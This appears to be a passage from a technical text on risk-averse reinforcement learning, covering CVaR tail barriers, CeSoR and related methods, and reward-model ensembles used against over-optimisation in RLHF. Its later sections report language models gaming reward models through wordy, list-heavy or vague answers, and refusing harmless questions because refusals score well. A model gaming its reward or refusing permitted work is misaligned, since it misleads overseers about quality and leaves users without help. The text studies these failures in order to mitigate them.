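Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in an 8 by 8 maze. A simulated agent starts at a random point in the lower left and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and the episode ends after 160 steps if it hasn't arrived. The shortest path crosses a zone that a guard watches in 20% of episodes, and a longer path avoids the zone. The agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is there. If the guard is there, crossing loses the agent a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 32.

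An agent that crosses the zone loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average. It would lose slightly more from the extra steps on the longer path. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore take the short path, while one that maximises the average of its worst 5% of returns should take the long one.

The researchers trained three agents, each for 250 rounds of 400 episodes. The first used an ordinary policy gradient and ignored risk. The second, GCVaR, used the standard CVaR policy gradient. The third used the researchers' own method, CeSoR.

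| Agent | What it learned | Average return | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Short path | 4 | −63 |
| GCVaR | Reach neither guard nor target | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | Long path | 2 | −7 |

The figure of −63 is easy to check. The worst 5% of trips along the short path are the quarter of guarded trips with the largest payments. The top quarter of an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 averages 32 × (1 + ln 4), or about 76. Without a payment, the short path returns about 10, so those worst trips should average about −66.

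GCVaR learned a policy that scores −32 on its own objective, much worse than the long path's −7. At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long path. GCVaR correctly learned to avoid the short path, and the share of episodes that took the long path rose to as much as 50% by about the 15th round. But no long-path episode was among the worst 5% in any round, so the agent never learned from them.

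After about ten rounds, every episode in the worst 5% usually had a return of −32, having reached neither the guard nor the target. The updates were then zero except for the optimiser's momentum, which continued for a while in the direction of earlier updates that had favoured staying out of the guarded zone. By the 30th round, about 90% of all episodes returned exactly −32.

### The tail barrier

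Greenberg and colleagues call this stretch of identical bad returns a *tail barrier*. A policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if the worst fraction $\beta$ of its returns are all the same. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, every return in the tail is identical, so a small change to the policy can't alter their average and the gradient is zero, even if much better policies exist.

The agent can escape by luck if a round happens to contain so few barrier episodes that some better ones fall into the worst $\alpha$. Greenberg and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

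$$P(\text{escape within } n \text{ rounds}) \le n\, e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, $N$ is the number of episodes in each, $\beta$ is the fraction of the policy's returns at the barrier, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the agent learns from. Their example has a million rounds of 400 episodes, with $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\beta$ = 0.25. A typical round contains 100 barrier episodes, and the agent can learn something only if there are fewer than 20. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, so the chance of this in any one round is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a million rounds, the chance is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the 10⁻⁷ that they quote.

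The proof uses the fact that a trapped policy doesn't change. If the policy doesn't escape in a round, the gradient is zero, so the next round uses the same policy and has the same tiny chance of escape. Running more episodes per round makes escape even less likely, because the share of barrier episodes then stays closer to $\beta$.

The theorem's limit is much weaker for narrow barriers. For the maze's 250 rounds of 400 episodes, it is about 8% if $\beta$ is 0.15, but if $\beta$ is 0.10 it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The theorem also requires the returns to be exactly equal, which is common when rewards come in whole points and rare when they vary continuously. A policy that always reached its goal with the same return would also have a barrier, but its zero gradient would do no harm.

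Other training methods can fail in the same way. Greenberg and colleagues also tried distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The agent they trained this way to maximise CVaR in the maze also got a return of −32.

### A neutral start and harder practice

CeSoR, short for Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimisation, changes which episodes the agent learns from and which conditions it practises in.

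*Soft risk* is a schedule for the tail. The agent begins by learning from every episode, as a risk-neutral agent would, and the tail shrinks steadily to its target size over the first 80% of training. In round $m$ of $M$, the tail fraction is

$$\alpha' = \max\left(\alpha,\ 1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right)$$

In the maze, the tail covers 52.5% of episodes at round 100 and 5% from round 200 onwards. While the tail is wide, it includes both successes and failures, so the returns differ and the gradient isn't zero.

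*Over-sampling* makes difficult conditions more common in training. In the maze, the experimenters control how often the guard appears and how large the payments are. A separate program learns which settings go with low returns and uses them more often. It relies on the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events, and needs no information about what the settings mean. One fifth of the episodes still use the original conditions, in case the agent's changing behaviour makes different conditions difficult. The learner corrects for the over-sampling by giving less weight to conditions that are more common in training than in reality.

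Together, the two parts are meant to separate bad luck from bad choices. GCVaR's worst episodes mix large payments to the guard with aimless wandering. CeSoR deliberately samples more large payments but, at least at first, also learns from episodes in which the agent chose well.

Greenberg and colleagues tested over-sampling and soft risk separately. With over-sampling alone, the agent was as blind to the long path as GCVaR. With soft risk alone, it learned from long-path episodes but came to prefer the short path, which is better while the tail is wide. By the time the tail had narrowed enough for the long path to score higher, the agent no longer took it even by accident. A rough calculation that ignores differences in starting point suggests that the long path scores higher once the tail covers less than about three quarters of episodes. This happens about 50 rounds into training, so the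 agent had apparently stopped taking the long path by then.

It is less clear why over-sampling keeps the agent cautious during this period, since the learner's weights are supposed to cancel the extra emphasis on difficult conditions. The researchers kept the weights between 1/5 and 5 for stability, which would leave some of the emphasis in place. Over-sampling also gives the learner more examples of large payments, which makes its updates less noisy. Their ablations don't separate these explanations.

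### Following a car and running servers

GCVaR was also too cautious in two more realistic tasks, though it didn't stall completely. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds, staying as close as it can without a collision. The leading car picks a new action every 1.5 seconds and has a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so about 4% of episodes include an emergency stop. The agent sees the leading car's movements 0.7 seconds late.

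In the driving experiment, the tail was the worst 1% of episodes, so GCVaR had only four episodes to learn from in each round of 400. It stayed too far behind the car ahead and did worse than the risk-neutral agent even in that tail. CeSoR reduced the cost in the tail by 28% compared with the baselines. It left slightly more room than the risk-neutral agent and accelerated and braked less, which was enough to prevent that agent's rare collisions.

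In the other task, the agent decides every minute how many servers to run for user requests. A new server takes two minutes to start. About once in 72 one-hour episodes, a surge doubles the rate of requests. GCVaR ran eight servers all the time. CeSoR normally ran five and added more during a surge, while the risk-neutral agent normally ran four.

In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's costs were 17% lower than GCVaR's and 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's. Its average cost was 33% lower than GCVaR's and only 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's. In both tasks, removing either part of CeSoR worsened its average and tail results.

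CeSoR beat GCVaR on the measure that GCVaR was trained to maximise. GCVaR could therefore have scored better by being less cautious, so the objective can't explain its excess caution.

### Remedies that leave the environment alone

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, object that over-sampling requires control over the environment, which is unrealistic for many tasks. They instead build the cautious policy from two others:

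$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \left(1 - w(s)\right)\pi^n(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^n$ is a risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ is an adjustable one, and $w(s)$ is the probability of using $\pi'$ in state $s$. The idea is that an agent needs to be careful only in some states. For example, a driver on an almost empty motorway can simply follow the road. The risk-neutral policy keeps taking the agent to its goal, so fewer episodes end with the same low return, and the agent can use all its episodes to improve that policy.

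In their version of the maze, each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 10. One square on the shortest path gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. The cautious route differs from the risk-neutral policy only at the start, and after training $w$ was high only around the starting square.

This test favoured the method, because Luo and colleagues gave the agent the best risk-neutral policy at the start. In harder tasks the agent learned the risk-neutral policy during training from stored episodes, because a fixed, pre-trained network often led to a poor cautious policy. Mead and colleagues add that the method helps most when cautious and risk-neutral agents would act alike in most situations, which one can't generally assume.

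Mead and colleagues' own method, *return capping*, keeps every episode but limits how much a good one can count. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(R,\, C)\right]$$

where $R$ is an episode's return and $C$ is the cap. They prove that if $C$ is the value at risk of the best policy for CVaR, any policy that maximises this capped average also maximises CVaR. The proof splits the average at the edge of the tail. Within the tail, no policy can beat the one with the best CVaR. Above the tail, no policy can average more than $C$. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy with the same capped average must reach them too.

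If returns in the Guarded Maze are capped at −7, the long path's CVaR, an episode that reaches neither guard nor target still counts as −32. Nearly every trip along the long path counts as −7, so the agent has a clear reason to prefer that path. The short path averages roughly −11, because the cap removes most of the benefit of an unguarded crossing but leaves the large payments unchanged.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the agent estimates it from the value at risk of its recent episodes. This could bring the barrier back, because an agent that has learned to stay put has a value at risk of −32, and with that cap its successes would count for no more than its failures. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap slightly above the return from doing nothing. They argue that if a task is worth doing cautiously, some policy should beat doing nothing.

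They also criticise soft risk, because an agent that starts out risk-neutral can get stuck with that policy when the cautious one is very different. In one of their test tasks, a gambler starts with 16 tokens and places six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected total, about 268 tokens, but leaves the gambler with nothing in 74% of games.

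Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR is the average of the values at risk within the tail. They write the objective in both forms and combine them:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\left[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(G)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\beta$ is a level drawn uniformly from the tail. The two terms are equal, so the weight $\omega$ doesn't affect which policy is best, but the terms lead to different updates. For the second term, the agent learns to predict the return from each state at every quantile. It can improve these predictions at every step of every episode, including the successful ones.

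To use the predictions, the agent keeps track of the return it still needs. Suppose it is aiming for a total of 2 and its first step gives −1. It now needs 3 from the next state, so it finds the lowest quantile at which the predicted return from that state is 3, and uses that quantile to judge its next action.

Luo and Delage compared the methods on three tasks, with 10 training runs for each method and only 20 episodes per update. One task is a maze similar to the 2024 one. In the lunar-landing task, touching down on the right adds a random reward that averages zero, and in the pendulum task, moving to the right of centre does the same at every step. A cautious agent should avoid the right side in both of these tasks.

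| Method | Maze | Lunar landing | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | Failed to learn a reasonable policy | Slow to reach high returns | Cautious, but learned slowly |
| Mixture policy | Not compared | Only slightly better than the CVaR policy gradient | Faster than the CVaR policy gradient, slower than return capping |
| Return capping | High returns, but some runs didn't settle on the long path | High returns, but still landed on the right at times | High returns, but didn't reliably avoid the noisy side |
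| Quantile gradients | Settled quickly on the long path | Landed on the left almost every time | High returns and cautious |

Return capping fell short in the maze even though Luo and Delage gave it the correct cap. They left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment, so the table doesn't show whether quantile gradients would beat it. They also haven't proved that their quantile updates lead to the best policy from every starting point.

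### Solving the objective exactly

On a small problem, computing the best policy for the agent's objective exactly, without any learning, shows whether the objective or training causes the blindness. If that policy stays put when a safe and rewarding plan is available, the objective causes it. If only the trained agent stays put, the cause is training. On a problem too large to solve exactly, finding a policy that scores higher than the trained agent on the same objective shows that training fell short.

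The running example with three reward hypotheses is small enough to solve by hand. With the detour closed, the robot can either take the short way or stay put, and taking the short way is better under every hypothesis.

| Objective | Short way | Stay put | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-state minimum | −4 | 0 | Stay put |
| Mean minus whole-plan variance, $c = 1$ | −4 | 0 | Stay put |
| Whole-plan minimum | 2 | 0 | Short way |
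| CVaR over the worst third of hypotheses | 2 | 0 | Short way |

A robot that stays put is correctly optimizing its objective if that objective is the per-state minimum or this variance penalty, but under the whole-plan minimum or CVaR, staying put is the result of a training failure.

In the Guarded Maze, blindness to success can come from either training or the objective, depending on which objective the agent uses. With CVaR, the cause is training, because the long path scores −7 and staying put scores −32. If the agent instead maximises its expected return minus $c$ times the variance, staying put still scores −32, since its return never varies. The long path has an average return of 2, but its worst 5% of returns average 9 points less, which implies a variance of at least 4. At $c = 10$, it scores −38 or lower. The short path has a variance of about 370 and scores below −3,600. Staying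 put is then the best of the three plans, so an agent that learns to stay put has been trained successfully, and its blindness to success comes from the objective.

The evidence on Liampas's robots points to the objective. His penalty gives every square a fixed reward, and Q-learning usually finds the best policy on a grid of 144 squares. An exact planner could confirm almost instantly that the robots found it, which would rule out too little training as the cause. Some of their caution may still have been justified.

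CeSoR can't fix an objective whose best policy is to stay put, because it departs from the original objective only temporarily. For the last fifth of training, its tail is back at the intended size. Applying the same idea to the variance penalty in the maze would mean raising $c$ gradually from 0 to 10. The agent would first learn to reach the target and then, if training went well, learn to stay away from it. Greenberg and colleagues also keep the policy that scores best on the objective during validation, so they would discard an earlier version that still reached the target.

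The later methods also maximise CVaR, so they have the same limit. Return capping sets its minimum cap on the assumption that the best policy does better than doing nothing. The work by Greenberg and colleagues could therefore help Liampas's robots only if he also replaced the per-state penalty with something like CVaR over the whole plan. The new objective might then be enough, since an exact planner wouldn't need CeSoR.

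### Random guards and unknown rewards

The risk in all these training experiments is outcome randomness. Greenberg and colleagues describe conditions such as the guard's presence as epistemic uncertainty, to distinguish them from variation in the agent's own actions, but the guard's presence is set at random in each episode. Unlike Alice's robot, the agent also receives its true rewards throughout training.

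Whether a robot like Alice's could develop the same blindness in training depends on how it uses its reward hypotheses. Suppose the detour is closed and an untrained robot stays put in 90% of its episodes and takes the short way in the rest. One way to train it is to draw a hypothesis at random for each episode and score the episode under that hypothesis alone. Staying put then returns 0, and the short way returns 2 or 8. The worst 5% of episodes all return 0, so a CVaR policy gradient gives the robot nothing to learn from. CeSoR's over-sampling would be easy to apply, since the robot draws the hypotheses from its own posterior, but it wouldn't help because staying put returns 0 under every hypothesis. The robot would need soft risk to learn from its trips along the short way.

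PG-BROIL, the policy-gradient version of BROIL, avoids this barrier because it averages over the episodes before selecting the worst hypotheses. The untrained robot's expected returns are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Taking the short way more often raises all three, so even a robot that considers only the worst hypotheses learns to take it.

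## Do these penalties help when rewards are learned by neural networks?

Nobody can write a formula that scores every answer to every question. Developers of language models therefore train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer, and they use its scores as the reward. The reward model has the same weakness as Alice's proxy. It is fairly reliable on answers like those in its training data, but it can be badly wrong about others.

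This approach, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model $r$ learns scores that fit their choices through the formula

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)\right)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers. If the first answer scores 2 more than the second, the formula predicts that 88% of people would prefer it.

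Developers use the scores in two ways. They can train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, usually while subtracting a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave before this training. Or they can leave the model unchanged and use *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the highest-scoring one.

At first, higher-scoring answers are better. With further optimisation, the model or the search finds more answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, a kind of reward hacking. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

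### An ensemble in place of a posterior

A single score does not show how uncertain it is. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose estimated rewards are almost equal. Ordinary training favours the action with the slightly higher estimate, even if that estimate is much less certain.

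The usual remedy is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat each one as a reward hypothesis. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ by taking either their minimum or their mean minus a variance penalty:

$$\min_i\, r_i(x,y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar r(x,y) - c\,\mathrm{Var}_i\left(r_i(x,y)\right)$$

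An ensemble usually has about five members, which is a small sample from a posterior. The lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so taking the minimum over five members is much less cautious than taking it over 100 sampled hypotheses.

A reward model usually scores a whole answer at once, so there are no separate states to penalise, and per-state and whole-plan penalties are mostly the same. They can still differ across prompts. Suppose an adventurous answer to one prompt scores −5 under the first reward model and +8 under the second, an adventurous answer to another prompt scores the reverse, and plain answers score 0. Giving both adventurous answers averages 1.5 under either model, but taking the minimum score for each prompt rejects both. Users may prefer this, since each sees only one answer.

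A variance penalty still treats unusually high scores as risk when reward models score whole answers. Suppose three reward models score one answer at 2, 2 and 8, like the returns of the short way, and all score a bland answer at 0. A coefficient above 0.5 again selects the bland answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that avoids this mistake:

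$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}\right)$$

The rule models an adversary who can make low scores more probable but is penalized for departing from the ensemble's distribution, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The rule approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. At $\beta = 1$, the answer with scores of 2, 2 and 8 gets about 2.4, so it still beats the bland one.

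If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. For the same three scores at $\beta = 1$, this version gives 4 − 8/2 = 0, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the simpler version for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

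### Centring the scores

The cautious rules also need a reference point, because human comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. If training happens to give one reward model much lower scores than the others, the minimum rule uses only that model's scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training, equal to a constant times $(r(x,y_1) + r(x,y_2))^2$. This pulls the average score of each pair of training answers towards zero, so the ensemble members have roughly the same reference point. Coste and colleagues don't describe a step like this.

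*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a language model's score relative to that of a fixed reference model, much as one version of BROIL compares a plan with the demonstrator's. Ranking answers to the same prompt with a single reward model doesn't require a common zero, but the model's score and the penalty must still be on comparable scales.

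### Large gains in a simulated test

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with simulated human feedback, using a set-up adapted from Gao and colleagues. Instead of people, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and much smaller reward models learned from these labels. In one version the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree on about that share of pairs. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

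The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers measured true quality by the gold model's score, for best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers and for reinforcement learning over 3,000 steps.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with single reward models, or about 75% with the noisy labels. Neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

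In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final quality. The cautious rules also made the language model less likely to give answers that the ensemble disagreed about. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean reward, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

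In best-of-n sampling, though, much of the benefit came from averaging the reward models rather than from caution. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, the mean beat single reward models in 57.8% of comparisons, the minimum in 58.3% and the variance penalty in 58.2%. Caution made more difference in reinforcement learning. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the mean won 56.2% of comparisons and the variance penalty won 63.1%.

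Coste and colleagues used a variance coefficient of 0.5 and found that most reasonable values worked well. Hahami and colleagues would set it to $1/(2\beta)$, with $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient. For a KL coefficient of 0.01 this gives 50, a hundred times the value Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen coefficient may make up for poor uncertainty estimates, and they allow a different $\beta$ in the penalty. They ran no experiments, so it isn't known whether their default would work.

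A good gold score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the sample answers show. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The cautious versions didn't repeat themselves, but their four answers put the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained network would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, with up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each network five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

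The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they often disagreed about new answers. Two models built from different pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

In a summarisation task, researchers used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with the starting model's output. The chosen summary won 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% with the average of five models fine-tuned from the same network, and 90% with the average of five from different networks. More cautious ways of combining the scores added little. The mean usually did as well as any other rule, the minimum was worse overall, and subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries.

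Ensembles still failed when their members all overrated the same thing:

- In a task that rewarded helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- In ordinary summarisation, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer chances to be wrong.

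In the third case, the language model seems to have found a safe behavior that scored well but was less useful. This resembles blindness to success, but the reward for accuracy caused it. A risk penalty could not have, because the ensemble in this analysis used the plain mean.

Penalising disagreement among reward models doesn't fix mistakes they share. Suppose each model's score is the true reward plus an error with a variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five models lowers the variance of the error only to 0.84, but the variance among their scores is only about 0.2, so the penalty is small. If the errors were independent, the average would have an error variance of 0.2, and the variance among the scores would be about 1. The more correlated the errors are, the less averaging helps and the smaller the penalty becomes.

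Later theory is consistent with this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model keeps its gains under the true reward if the reward model is close enough to the true reward, and derives how quickly averaging over separate training runs helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that no single way of combining scores is best, because each trades off bias and variance differently. It acknowledges that even ensemble members with different pretraining share some failures. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who used ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to request from people and did no better than choosing at random.

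### Penalties tested since 2025

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) retested the simple rules with more recent models in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against reward models with 8 billion. A separate model compared the language model's answers with those of GPT-4o, a much larger system. The table shows each method's highest win rate and the number of training steps before quality began to fall.

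| Reward | Steps before decline | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean minus variance, $c = 0.5$ | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles postponed the decline but hardly changed the best result. A developer who could tell when to stop training would gain almost nothing from them, and they use five times as much computation as a single reward model. The delay is still useful because in practice it is hard to see when true quality has peaked. Ensembles can need less computation if members share most of their network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several such designs and cites a comparison in which small trainable adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers.

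Sun and colleagues also checked whether the members of an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar material. In an ensemble trained mostly on chat, the members disagreed about as much on chat as they did on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. This is a serious problem for the penalties, because they can't protect against unfamiliar answers unless the members disagree more about those answers.

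Their own reward model outputs a mean and a spread for each answer. The penalty measures how much this distribution overlaps with those of other answers. It rose on unfamiliar material and also when the researchers added contradictory labels to the training data, so it mixes missing knowledge with disagreement between people.

The method can also give a low penalty to an answer whose score is far above all the others, even though a hacked answer would also be expected to score unusually high. This is because the penalty depends on how much the answers' scores overlap. Two answers with a spread of 1 overlap completely if their means are the same, but the overlap falls to about 0.14 if their means are 4 apart. The method still had the highest win rate, but it isn't clear that caution was the reason.

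Xu and colleagues make the reward model itself pessimistic. They repeatedly use it to select the best of several answers, then adjust it to score those answers lower relative to the reference model's answers. The reward model must also keep fitting the human comparisons, which limits how pessimistic it can become. In a summarisation task, selecting summaries with the adjusted reward model raised the win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

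They also trained a language model on the pessimistic scores without any KL penalty. Its style moved far from that of its training data, but it still performed about as well as leading alternatives, or better. They argue that KL penalties are too cautious about some good policies, because these penalties apply to any large departure from familiar behaviour, whether or not the reward model is wrong about it.

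### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Other methods penalise unfamiliarity directly instead of relying on disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises rewards that depend on features poorly represented in the starting model's answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, and proves that its shortfall from the best answer shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

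Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions were worse on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter language model, using questions with known correct answers and choosing the best of up to 512 attempts. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

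Each cell below gives the highest accuracy for any number of attempts, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

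These gains are in correctness, measured without a second reward model as judge. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone picked a correct answer from 512 candidates only 1.7% of the time. But on both of the harder sets, familiarity alone beat the combined score, so including the reward model's score made the choices worse. The penalty helped on those sets largely by outweighing the reward model.

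Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the bad formatting probably made this answer look unfamiliar. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

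*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes a way to handle mistakes that reward models share. Its method, Dynalize, identifies bad patterns that emerge while the language model is training and adds penalties for them, so it doesn't depend on reward models disagreeing. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and led to better answers than using the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the bad patterns didn't prevent hacking, and raised its accuracy only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The main drawbacks are that a judge has to check every answer during training and that the method can penalise only patterns it has identified.

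### Do penalties make answers bland?

An unfamiliarity penalty could easily favour bland answers, because a strong enough penalty selects whatever looks most typical. This did no harm in Yu and colleagues' tests, where a conventional solution is as good as an original one, but it might do more harm when the task is to write a poem or come up with a research idea. Yu and colleagues themselves criticise a rival method by Huang and colleagues as too conservative, because it keeps the program from choosing better answers that are slightly unusual.

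These experiments provide no direct evidence on whether the penalties made answers blander, because they measure accuracy, win rates or the scores of a larger reward model. The indirect evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that raising their penalty weight from 10 to 50 stopped the language model from learning a stable strategy. This shows that excessive caution can ruin training, but not that the answers were bland.

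However, Sun and colleagues give two examples in which the language model trained without a penalty refused harmless questions, while the one trained with a penalty answered them. If a reward model overrates safe-sounding answers, a language model can exploit it by refusing, and a penalty may then make the language model more useful. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that a pessimistic reward model needn't keep a language model close to familiar answers.

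### Counting the good answers that caution loses

A better experiment would count good answers lost as well as bad answers avoided. Suppose a penalty changes the chosen answer for 100 prompts, and the new answer is better 70 times and worse 30 times. An overall win rate would show an improvement, but not which good answers were lost in the other 30 cases. Those answers might have nothing in common, or they might all be novel, which would be evidence of blindness to success.

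Best-of-n sampling is a good first test because the language model stays fixed and every rule can be applied to the same answers. If a rule fails to select a good answer, the cause is the scoring rather than failed training. The baseline should be the mean of the same ensemble, since a comparison with a single reward model would attribute the benefits of averaging to caution.

People would then rate the answers on which the rules disagree, without knowing which rule chose each answer, and separately rate how unusual each answer is. A larger reward model is a poor substitute for these raters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that one trained on the same preference data missed some of the reward hacking that an independent judge detected.

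Researchers could measure one kind of blindness without human ratings by counting how often a variance penalty rejects an answer that every reward model in the ensemble scores higher than the selected answer. Selecting by the minimum or the mean can never do this, so every such case results from the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues' coefficient of 0.5 may be low enough to make such cases rare, but a coefficient of 50 would probably produce many.
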